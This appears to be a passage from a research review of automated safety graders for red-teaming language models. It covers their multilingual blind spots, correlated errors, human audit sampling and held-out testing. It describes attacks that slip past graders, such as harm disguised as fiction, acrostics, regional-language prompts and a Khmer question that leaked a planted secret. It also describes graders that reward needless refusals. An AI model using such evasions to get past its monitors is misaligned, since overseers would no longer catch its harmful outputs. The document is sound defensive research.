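Publishing a grader's recall would help people interpret a safety figure, but it wouldn't catch any more failures. To catch more, developers can use a better grader, give the existing one more to read, or combine several graders that make different mistakes.

The simplest upgrade is a stronger model. When Rajput and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 or GPT-5 mini on hard mathematics problems, the share of wrong answers that the grader missed fell from 42% to between 5% and 9%. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of the answers when only 39% were wrong, so it must have rejected about 15% of the correct ones. Skill at mathematics also may not help a grader recognise disguised harm. In Lee and colleagues' audit, two much more capable graders missed nearly all the harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed.

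Developers can also retrain a grader on its known mistakes, as ARES does with its reward model, but someone has to find those mistakes first.

### Graders for more languages

Training graders on more languages seems to make their accuracy more even across languages. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives separate scores for each language on one set of test responses, which allows a fairer comparison than averages from different sets. WildGuard's F1 is 74.5 in English but 44.4 in Arabic, and Llama Guard 4's is 66.4 in English and 46.8 in Arabic. The largest Qwen3Guard model, in its stricter mode, scores between 76.6 and 78.4 in all nine languages listed separately, so it still makes many mistakes, but about equally often in each language.

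For languages with little digital text, developers may need to collect new data. *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested graders on harmful and harmless requests in ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa and Wolof. Nearly half of the specialised safety graders had an F1 of about 53 or lower. Llama Guard and WildGuard mostly missed harm, while the others mostly flagged harmless requests. The researchers then trained a 270-million-parameter grader that did about as well as a ShieldGemma model more than 30 times larger.

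A grader this small is cheap to run, but the data behind it was expensive because three paid native speakers had to label each of about 2,000 prompts per language as safe or unsafe. The new grader's results may also overstate how well it works, because the same language model wrote the training and test prompts. And it labels only users' requests, so it can't be used to check whether a model complied.

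Translating English training data costs less, but it can copy its mistakes into other languages. *IndicGuard* (2026) describes a dataset with 33,416 entries in each of several Indian languages. The entries kept the safety labels of the English originals, so a wrong label in English would be wrong in every language. *CultureGuard* (2025) adapted examples to other cultures, translated them, then translated them back into English and had an English grader check that the safety label hadn't changed. This check can catch a bad translation, but not a harm that the English grader misses in both versions.

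### Translating before grading

A developer can also translate the transcript itself and give it to an English grader. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a paper from Meta, tested this on toxic comments written by people. In 13 of 16 languages, the best combination of translator and English classifier beat the best ready-made classifier that read the original. But against classifiers trained on the same kind of text in the same language, translation won in only three of seven cases.

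Translation helped most in languages with plenty of text and good translation systems, so it helps least where graders are probably weakest. Chat models sometimes refused to translate toxic comments. In red-teaming, such a refusal could keep a harmful transcript from reaching a grader. Extra training in translation reduced the refusals, but it could make detection worse in languages with little text.

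Better instructions may sometimes be enough. *Where Privacy Risk Lives in English-Source Multilingual RAG* (2026) reports on a grader that decides whether to block queries. With instructions written only for English, it blocked 97.7% of the Chinese test queries. Translating the queries into English first raised the rate to 99.0%, and multilingual instructions raised it to 100%. The differences are small, but changing the instructions takes almost no effort.

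### What the grader gets to read

Llama Guard 3 normally scores single messages. *TRACE* gave it the whole conversation and told it to label a harmless-looking message unsafe if the conversation was heading towards harm.

Some graders use this extra context much better than others. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* compares graders that read whole conversations, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On conversations written by people, Qwen3Guard scored 0.997 and a small version of Llama Guard 3 scored 0.695, although such graders had been nearly perfect on artificial conversations. Rereading a 20-turn conversation after every turn also takes more computing, because the grader processes 210 turns instead of 20. For triage after a test has finished, one reading is enough.

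Graders can also lack information other than earlier turns. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) asked three graders to find factual errors, with and without the source material. The most expensive grader cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. Without the source, the graders' balanced accuracy (the average of recall and specificity) was between 0.565 and 0.587, not far above chance. With it, they scored between 0.775 and 0.795, so the worst grader with the source did much better than the best one without it.

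In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't include the cost. A grader that read only this answer found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it could also read the passages, it found that one of them gave a price range.

A safety verdict can also depend on something outside the response, such as the usage policy or the product's system prompt, though Kumar and colleagues did not test harmfulness. The grader may not need all of that material. In their tests, giving the grader only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, preserved 98% of the recall, with slightly more false alarms. Having the grader cite a numbered sentence for every complaint reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer and barely affected recall.

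Giving the grader a reference answer helped less reliably. When it had a correct summary as well as the news article, it wrongly flagged 70% of the correct sentences, up from 31%, apparently because it flagged anything the reference summary left out. A reference answer did help on questions with only one right answer. Safe responses to a request can differ as much as good summaries do, so showing a safety grader one approved response could also increase false alarms.

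An uninformed grader can do more damage when a model acts on its reports. Kumar and colleagues had a model revise 1,080 responses to prompts with specific requirements that a program could check. The original responses met about 84% of the requirements. They met 70% after one revision guided by a grader that had read only the responses, compared with 87% when the model was told to revise without a report.

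When the model revised its work using the grader's reports, it fixed 90 requirements but broke 331 that it had already met. When it revised without a report, it fixed 98 and broke 56. The grader had wrongly reported 185 of the 331 as violations, and the model broke the rest while editing something else. On a smaller set, three rounds of grading and revision lowered the share of requirements met from 85% to 68%. Letting the grader see the user's request but not the requirements did nearly as much harm.

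These models revised individual answers without being trained in the process, so the size of the effect may not carry over to safety training. But a remediation loop with an uninformed grader could have the same problem, because the model would be revising responses that were fine.

### Separate labels and a free check

A single safe-or-unsafe verdict doesn't show that a response refused first and then helped. WildGuard and Qwen3Guard label harm and refusal separately, so they can mark a response as both harmful and a refusal. The graders in Bin Safi's test had to choose one label from a list, and the small ones labeled most of the harmful answers they missed "evasive".

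Separate labels help only if they are accurate. In Lee and colleagues' runs, WildGuard still rewarded responses that refused and then complied. In one test, the largest Qwen3Guard model recognised 98.6% of refusals, but about 17% of the responses it labelled as refusals were not refusals. A team that skipped every response labelled as a refusal would risk skipping some that partially complied.

Azime and colleagues found that, in African languages, models often failed to help with a harmful request only because their responses were garbled, incomplete or irrelevant. Developers can mistake these responses for refusals too, which makes a model look safer than it is. The researchers trained a refusal detector for these languages that reached an F1 score above 90, while an existing multilingual detector scored below 70.

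Labels also allow a check without human readers. Bin Safi compares how often different graders use each label on the same responses. The table shows how many of each model's 900 responses each grader labelled "comply".

| Grader | Qwen responses | Gemma responses | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9 | 0 | Suspicious |
| Gemma-2-9B | 15 | 8 | Suspicious |
| Qwen3-8B | 64 | 51 | Suspicious |
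| Llama-3.3-70B | 110 | 67 | Passes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 152 | 128 | Passes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 198 | 179 | Passes |
| gpt-oss-120b | 204 | 161 | Passes |
| gpt-oss-20b | 223 | 164 | Passes |

A grader is flagged if it uses a label no more than a third as often as the grader with the second-highest count, which for the Qwen responses means 68 times or fewer. Bin Safi uses the second-highest count because a single grader that overuses a label could distort the comparison. For example, ALLaM-2-7B labelled 435 of the Qwen responses "comply", and a cutoff at a third of that count would have flagged Llama-3.3-70B. The revised check also ignores any grader that agrees with the reference less often than a program that always printed the most common label.

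The check is worth running, but it misses narrower blind spots. Llama-3.3-70B passes it, although the model caught only 2 of the 41 harmful answers written as fiction. Developers could look for these blind spots by counting labels separately for each attack format or language.

The check also gives no result unless at least one grader uses the label on 10% of the responses. With a third tested model, no grader used "comply" on more than 8.6%, so the check gave no result even though Llama-3.1-8B caught only 2 of 41 harmful answers. A successful safety fix will often push the rate below 10%, and the grader's recall is likely to have fallen by then too. The check can also miss a blind spot that every grader shares, because their counts will look alike.

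### When different graders make the same mistakes

Suppose four graders each miss half of the failures of a certain kind. If their misses are independent, only about 6% of those failures (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) get past all four. If they all miss the same failures, half still get through.

Using graders from different companies doesn't guarantee different mistakes. In Bin Safi's data, neither Meta's Llama-3.1-8B nor Google's Gemma-2-9B caught any of the 41 harmful answers written as fiction. Adding gpt-oss-20b would have brought the total to 37.

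Gupta and Joshi mention an estimate from Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) that nine leading graders carry only about two effective votes. Kohli gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with their most common label.

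The number of effective votes is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ)

where *k* is the number of graders and φ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they coincide. Kohli measured φ = 0.39, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. However many graders with this correlation a developer added, the total would never exceed about 2.6.

All nine graders were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Graders from the same company had only slightly more correlated errors than graders from different companies, and the two graders with the most similar errors were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the graders to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.46.

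Kohli's task wasn't safety grading, and many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous. But even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine graders had only 2.7 effective votes, so ambiguity doesn't explain everything. A similar test on safety transcripts would need human labels. *ShallowDefend* (2026) reports only a moderate correlation between safety graders' verdicts, which doesn't establish that they miss different harms. Two graders can agree on easy transcripts because both are right, or disagree because one raises many false alarms. Only the correlation between their misses shows how much harm they would overlook together.

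Graders that use different methods might make more varied errors than graders from different companies. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) describes a grader that sees only the response and infers what request it would answer. An opening warning or a fictional setting might mislead this grader less, but the grader could have blind spots of its own.

### Sending every disagreement to a person

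Developers usually combine graders by majority vote, but this can overrule the only grader that detected a failure. A more cautious rule passes a transcript only if every grader passes it, and sends the rest to a person. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) tests a similar rule that accepts database code only when all graders agree.

Rajput and colleagues tested the cautious rule in their simulation, giving each grader an independent blind region. With four graders instead of one, the share of wrong answers that got through fell from 76% to 40%, and the error floor after training fell from 0.25 to 0.14. Four independent regions that each cover 70% of the data should all overlap on only 24% of it. The share that got through was higher than 24% because the graders also accepted some wrong answers outside their blind regions.

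This is a substantial improvement, but the researchers built the independence into the simulation, and real graders would probably do worse. The rule also needs four grading calls for every answer, plus any human work.

Judging by Kohli's figures, the rule can help even when errors are correlated. A majority vote got 280 of the 1,000 pairs wrong. The graders were unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on 29 of those. People could have removed about 90% of the majority vote's errors by judging all the other pairs correctly, but they would have had to read 681 pairs.

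People might have to read even more in practice. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) reports that three graders all agreed on only about 22% of some 280,000 responses. Sending every disagreement to a person would have meant reading almost 220,000 responses. Two of the three graders were small and the responses came from fifteen quite different tests, so a better panel should disagree less often.

False alarms account for much of this work. Suppose a developer has a million transcripts, 10,000 of them harmful. Each grader catches about half of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. The table shows how many transcripts people would have to read if they reviewed every one flagged by at least one grader and false alarms were independent across graders.

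| Graders | Harmful transcripts sent | Harmless transcripts sent |
|---|---|---|
| One | 5,000 | 49,500 |
| Four, independent misses | 9,400 | 184,000 |
| Four, partly shared misses | 7,100 | 184,000 |
| Four, identical misses | 5,000 | 184,000 |

In the third row, every grader misses the same 28% of the harmful transcripts, and each independently misses 30% of the rest. These rates give roughly the correlation that Kohli measured. More graders of the same kind would never catch that 28%, but each one would add false alarms. Catching them takes an audit or a grader that makes different mistakes.

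### When a grader is too sensitive

High recall often comes with many false alarms, even from a single grader. *SARSteer* (2025) compared its grader with human labels on 500 responses from models that process speech. The grader missed 3 of 186 harmful responses but flagged 43 of 314 harmless ones, often because the topic sounded dangerous.

A panel of graders doesn't necessarily solve this either. In *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a majority vote of automated graders flagged 352 of 1,435 responses to harmless prompts, while people judged only about 45 harmful. The graders also missed 42% of the responses that people considered harmful.

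A false alarm during triage only wastes a reader's time, but during training it pushes the model towards needless refusals like those that Lee and colleagues and Alibaba's developers saw. It therefore makes sense to use a sensitive panel to choose what people read, while keeping its unchecked flags out of the reward.

Penalising refusals can counter this, but it gives harmful responses that the grader misses a larger advantage over refusals. In Alibaba's mixed reward for training with Qwen3Guard, a refusal could earn at most −5 and a response labelled unsafe at most −10. Any other response earned its full helpfulness score. The training prompts were all harmful requests, so a helpful, harmful response that the grader missed could earn more than a refusal.

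## How should human reading and new testing be spread?

People can catch some of the failures that every grader misses by reading transcripts the graders passed, and some tests can detect a failure without a grader. Both are slow and expensive, so a developer has to decide which transcripts people should read and which attacks to try next.

### Dividing 500 readings

In the invented example of 10,000 attacks, the grader flagged 400 of the 600 harmful responses and passed 9,600 transcripts as safe. Of the passed transcripts, 7,640 are easy to grade and include 40 harmful responses the grader missed, while 1,960 are hard to grade and include 160. A human reader will find a miss in about one in 190 of the easy transcripts and one in 12 of the hard ones.

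Suppose people have time to read 500 transcripts and never make a mistake. The table shows how many misses they would find on average.

| Transcripts read | Easy misses found | Hard misses found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 at random | 2.1 | 8.3 | 10.4 |
| 250 easy, 250 hard | 1.3 | 20.4 | 21.7 |
| 100 at random, 400 hard | 0.4 | 34.3 | 34.7 |
| 500 hard | 0 | 40.8 | 40.8 |

Reading the hard group gives a developer about four times as many training examples as reading at random. But a developer who reads only the hard group won't find the 40 misses in the easy group, and so can't estimate the total number of misses.

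For estimating the total, the even split works best of the four. The estimate would typically be off by about 47 from the true figure of 200, compared with about 60 for random reading. The most precise division gives each group a share of the reading proportional to

*N* × √(*p*(1 − *p*))

where *N* is the number of transcripts in the group and *p* is the share that are misses. Here that gives 253 easy transcripts and 247 hard ones. To scale the counts back up after an even split, the developer multiplies the easy misses by about 31 and the hard ones by about 8.

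All this assumes the developer can tell which transcripts are hard without relying on the grader's verdict. Possible signs include language, number of turns, attack format and an opening warning. Rajput and colleagues suggest checking the cases where the grader is least certain, though they did not test this. Such checks would not have caught the harmful responses that Jev confidently passed in Lee and colleagues' audit.

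### Why some reading has to stay random

A developer can send readers to a particular kind of transcript only if somebody already suspects it. Suppose all 40 misses in the easy group are acrostics, and nobody has thought of acrostics as a category. A random sample of 100 passed transcripts has a 34% chance of including at least one of them. If the developer draws a new sample in each of five similar rounds of testing, the chance rises to 88%. Once a reader notices one acrostic, the developer can search for others and have people read them first. In the table, keeping 100 of the 500 readings random finds only about six fewer misses.

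Random checks did little to repair the model in a simulation by Rajput and colleagues. They checked a random 40% of the items against the correct answers and added the errors the grader had missed to the training data. This lowered the error floor only from 0.25 to 0.22, whereas the floor was 0.14 with the four graders.

The researchers attribute this to most of the checks falling where the grader already worked. But the grader's blind region covered 70% of the data, so most random checks should have fallen inside it. More likely, the simulated program had little left to learn. Even with a perfect grader and training on every item, it got about 25% of answers wrong on its own. The checks seem only to have supplied training examples, whereas the extra graders also stopped wrong answers from reaching users. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how much an audit would help a language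 model.

Rajput and colleagues also recommend that people regularly label a small sample without using the grader. The case for this is stronger because the sample only has to measure the grader's misses, not fix them.

### Reserving part of the search

Human readers can only find failures that a test provoked, and an adaptive search tends to abandon attacks whose harm the grader misses. A quota prevents this by reserving a fixed number of attempts for each language and conversation length, regardless of earlier results.

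In the invented example, 2,000 of the 10,000 attacks produced hard transcripts. Of those, 200 were harmful, and the grader passed 160 of them. If an adaptive search had cut hard transcripts to 3% of attempts, only 30 would have been harmful, and the grader would have passed 24. The quota therefore raises the number of misses that readers could find from 24 to 160. It also raises the number of harmful responses that the grader flags from 6 to 40, but most of its benefit depends on people reading the passed transcripts.

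Quotas require many more attempts as the categories multiply. Ten languages and three conversation lengths make 30 combinations, so testing each one 100 times would take 3,000 attempts. Even then, if the model fails on 2% of attempts in one combination, there is a 13% chance that 100 attempts will show no failures there.

Developers could divide languages into tiers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes this approach in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), where CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The first tier would get full coverage, and developers would choose its languages by number of speakers, presence of people likely to cause harm, available resources, and variety of scripts and language families. The second tier would get basic coverage, and the third would have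 to meet a minimum standard of safety. The Forum recommends covering more languages when testing jailbreaks, because an attacker can use a language that few ordinary users speak.

Quotas based only on language names are too coarse, because the Forum also lists attacks that mix languages or write one language in another's script. In GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*, a Singapore official adds regional slang. Conversation length should have its own quota, because the Forum's tiers don't cover it and long conversations seem to hinder spillover more than language does.

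### Native speakers as testers

The Forum recommends that native speakers do the adversarial testing and warns that tests translated from English can miss harms with no English equivalent. Native speakers can also change their approach when an attack fails, as they did in Marx and Dunaiski's tests.

Singapore has organised two public exercises of this kind. The first, in late 2024, brought together 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology from nine Asian countries. The government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) describes the results in its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025). The experts tried to get four models to produce stereotypes, in one round in English and another in a regional language. They wrote as ordinary users would and flagged any response they considered biased. Trained annotators then accepted or rejected each flagged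 response.

In one example, a tester asked for a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use. The model gave each man a name typical of a different ethnic group, and the pairing of group and vice matched local stereotypes. Nothing in the wording is offensive, so a grader or reader would have to know what the names imply to notice the problem.

Annotators accepted 1,335 of the 2,209 flagged responses, about 25 for each expert in a half-day contest. They accepted 67.2% of those in regional languages and 49.2% of those in English. IMDA sees the gap as a sign that safeguards may be weaker outside English, but notes that the testers' command of each language may have affected it.

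The gap is weak evidence for that, because these are shares of flagged responses, not of all attempts. Some of the gap may also come from differences in how strict the judges were, since staff affiliated with IMDA judged the English responses and each country's own annotator judged those in the regional language.

The scoring rules also shaped what the testers found. Testers earned three points for a success with one prompt, two points for a success with two, and one point for a success with three. IMDA discouraged longer attempts because it wanted single-turn examples for a benchmark. As expected under these rules, 86.1% of the accepted failures took one prompt, but this figure is not evidence about long conversations. Testers also earned bonus points for covering several kinds of bias and for original approaches. A developer could use similar bonuses to fill quotas for neglected languages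 or longer conversations.

The second exercise did not require anyone to judge the responses. More than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries tried to extract protected data from simulated apps, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026). To succeed, a participant had to obtain a secret "flag" planted in the app.

In one comparison, an app leaked its data after 1.09 hours and 58 techniques in English. In Khmer, the same app leaked it immediately when asked whether it knew any special words. IMDA suggests that in Khmer the app may not have connected "special words" with the information it was protecting. This single case can't show how large the difference usually is. But planted secrets let developers compare languages without a grader, at least for leaks and other failures that a program can check.

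### Reports from outside

Outsiders can report failures that a developer's graders passed. In an online follow-up to Singapore's first challenge, 308 participants from seven countries flagged 3,104 responses over twelve days. Annotators accepted 1,887 of them, or 61%, nearly the same share as for the invited experts. Participants averaged about six accepted responses each, fewer than the experts did.

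These participants had training on the testing platform and a list of biases to look for, so ordinary users would probably send fewer useful reports. Users may complain about a biased or dangerous answer they got by accident, but they won't report getting help with a crime when that's what they wanted. Outside researchers and bug-bounty hunters can find some of these unreported failures because they look for misuse deliberately.

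Reports also need triage, and the blind spot returns if the developer uses the same grader to screen them. A grader that catches 20% of the harm in hard transcripts would dismiss 80 of 100 valid reports about them, so people need to read at least a random sample of the dismissed reports. Confirmed reports should also guide the search. In the urn model, they kept attempts going to the blind spot only if they were given substantial weight.

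### Adding cases where records are thin

A developer may have few recorded failures of a certain kind because the model is safe there, because nobody has tested it, or because the grader missed the failures. Writing new test cases for that category helps in the last two situations.

Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *StepSafe*, did this for a safety monitor, a model that watches an AI agent as it uses tools such as email or databases. Before each action, the monitor lets the agent continue, asks a question or stops it. The researchers added 512 harmful cases to the training data. They aimed 328 at the monitor's past errors, including false alarms, and 184 at categories with too few confirmed violations.

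Each harmful case is paired with a harmless one that is identical until one step, where a single detail differs, such as the recipient of a message or the agent's permission. The monitor can tell the two apart only by judging that step. A developer who adds harmful requests in Swahili could pair them with harmless ones in Swahili, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse every request in that language.

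The additions changed the mix of harmful training cases. The share in which the agent misstated or left out something important grew 7.9 times, and the share involving unsafe recovery or reporting after an incident grew 3.2 times. The categories for environmental harm and for violations caused by a faulty or contradictory policy remained almost empty.

Gu and colleagues report that the monitor did better on every measure with the added cases than without them. They tested all 512 together, so we can't tell how much the 184 gap-filling cases contributed. The categories came from a fixed list, and GPT-5.6 wrote and reviewed every case. A kind of harm that was absent from the list, or that GPT-5.6 doesn't recognise, would still be missing from the cases.

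### Testing a fix on material that did not shape it

A fix can look better than it is when the developer judges it with the same tests used to choose it. Suppose ten candidate fixes all leave a true failure rate of 10%, and the developer tries each one on 128 attacks. The best of the ten will show a failure rate of about 6% on average, by luck alone. On new attacks, it would fail about 10% of the time, like the others.

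The developer can hold back languages and graders for testing, as well as attacks. If a fix used only French and Hindi examples, results in Swahili show whether it works in languages the developer did not choose. A second grader can also help, but people still have to read some of the responses that both graders passed.

That reading takes more work than it might seem. In the hard group of the invented example, people who read 250 passed transcripts before the fix would find about 20 missed failures. If the fix halved the number of missed failures, they would find about 10 in another 250 transcripts afterwards. Even after reading 500 transcripts in total, they would have only borderline evidence that the drop wasn't due to chance.

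Held-out tests can also be too similar to the tests that guided the fix. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, had language models repeatedly rewrite small programs that check permission before they act, aiming to make them more efficient without making them less safe. Partway through, the researchers introduced a new dependency, such as a permission that lapses when someone revokes an earlier one. Some programs that had passed every earlier test then became unsafe. The test environment recorded each unauthorised action directly, so these failures were not grading errors.

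When the system kept using old test scores, it selected an unsafe program in 22 of 48 runs, even though each of those runs had a correct program in its archive. Updating the scores under the new rules reduced that number to zero on the main tests.

The researchers then ran tests that combined events in new ways and had not been used to select programs. On these tests, 3 of the 48 programs chosen with updated scores were unsafe, and another 2 failed in other ways. With the old scores, 25 had been unsafe, so the update removed most of the problem. In a separate comparison with longer runs, the system ran the current tests only when choosing a program from the archive. None of its 48 choices was unsafe on the main tests, but 6 were unsafe on the new combinations.

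These were controlled programming tasks, so the rates don't carry over to chatbots. But the experiment gives developers good reason to vary how they build held-out tests. Setting aside a tenth of a translated English prompt set would only check a fix against similar prompts. New conversations written by native speakers would be a harder test. The results for old scores also suggest that when developers improve a grader or change a policy, they should regrade transcripts that passed under the old one.

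A held-out test loses its value if developers keep using it to choose between fixes, or if its contents leak into training data. The Frontier Model Forum recommends protecting test sets and renewing them regularly. It warns that many multilingual tests are translations of older English ones, so a model trained on the English version has been indirectly exposed to the translations. It also wants developers to publish results by language, type of harm and testing method instead of a single score, and to report how often human raters disagreed.

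### What human reading costs

IMDA calls human red-teaming and annotation very resource-intensive. Its half-day contest required two workshops to define the biases and half a day of annotator training. The Forum says that work on weapons and cyberattacks requires people with both technical expertise and native fluency, and that few people have both. Export-control laws can also restrict who may read the prompts.

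IMDA plans to turn its examples into benchmarks and is looking for ways to automate testing. This would extend the native speakers' work to more tests, but a person or an automated grader would still have to grade the new responses. An automated grader would need to recognise stereotypes as indirect as the one in the prison conversation.

Reading harmful text can also affect readers, and the Forum asks developers to plan how to protect them. Readers are exposed to more of this text when they are sent where failures are more common. In the invented example, people who read only hard transcripts would see about 41 harmful responses instead of 10. In a language with few qualified readers, the same few people would see most of these responses.

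Readers also disagree with each other, as the two in Lee and colleagues' audit often did. In Singapore's first challenge, only 17 of the 2,209 flagged responses ended up marked as disputed, but each country had a single appointed annotator for its regional language, so the low count doesn't show that people would usually agree.

Readers' mistakes distort the results most in a random audit, because nearly everything they read is harmless. Suppose they wrongly call 2% of harmless responses harmful. In a random sample of 500, they would report about 10 false finds along with the 10 real misses, and the developer would estimate nearly 400 misses in total instead of 200. In 500 hard transcripts, they would report about 9 false finds along with 41 real ones.

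Having a second person check the 20 or so responses that the first reader called harmful would remove many of the false finds for little extra work. To find what the first reader missed, the second person would also have to read some of the transcripts that the first reader called safe.
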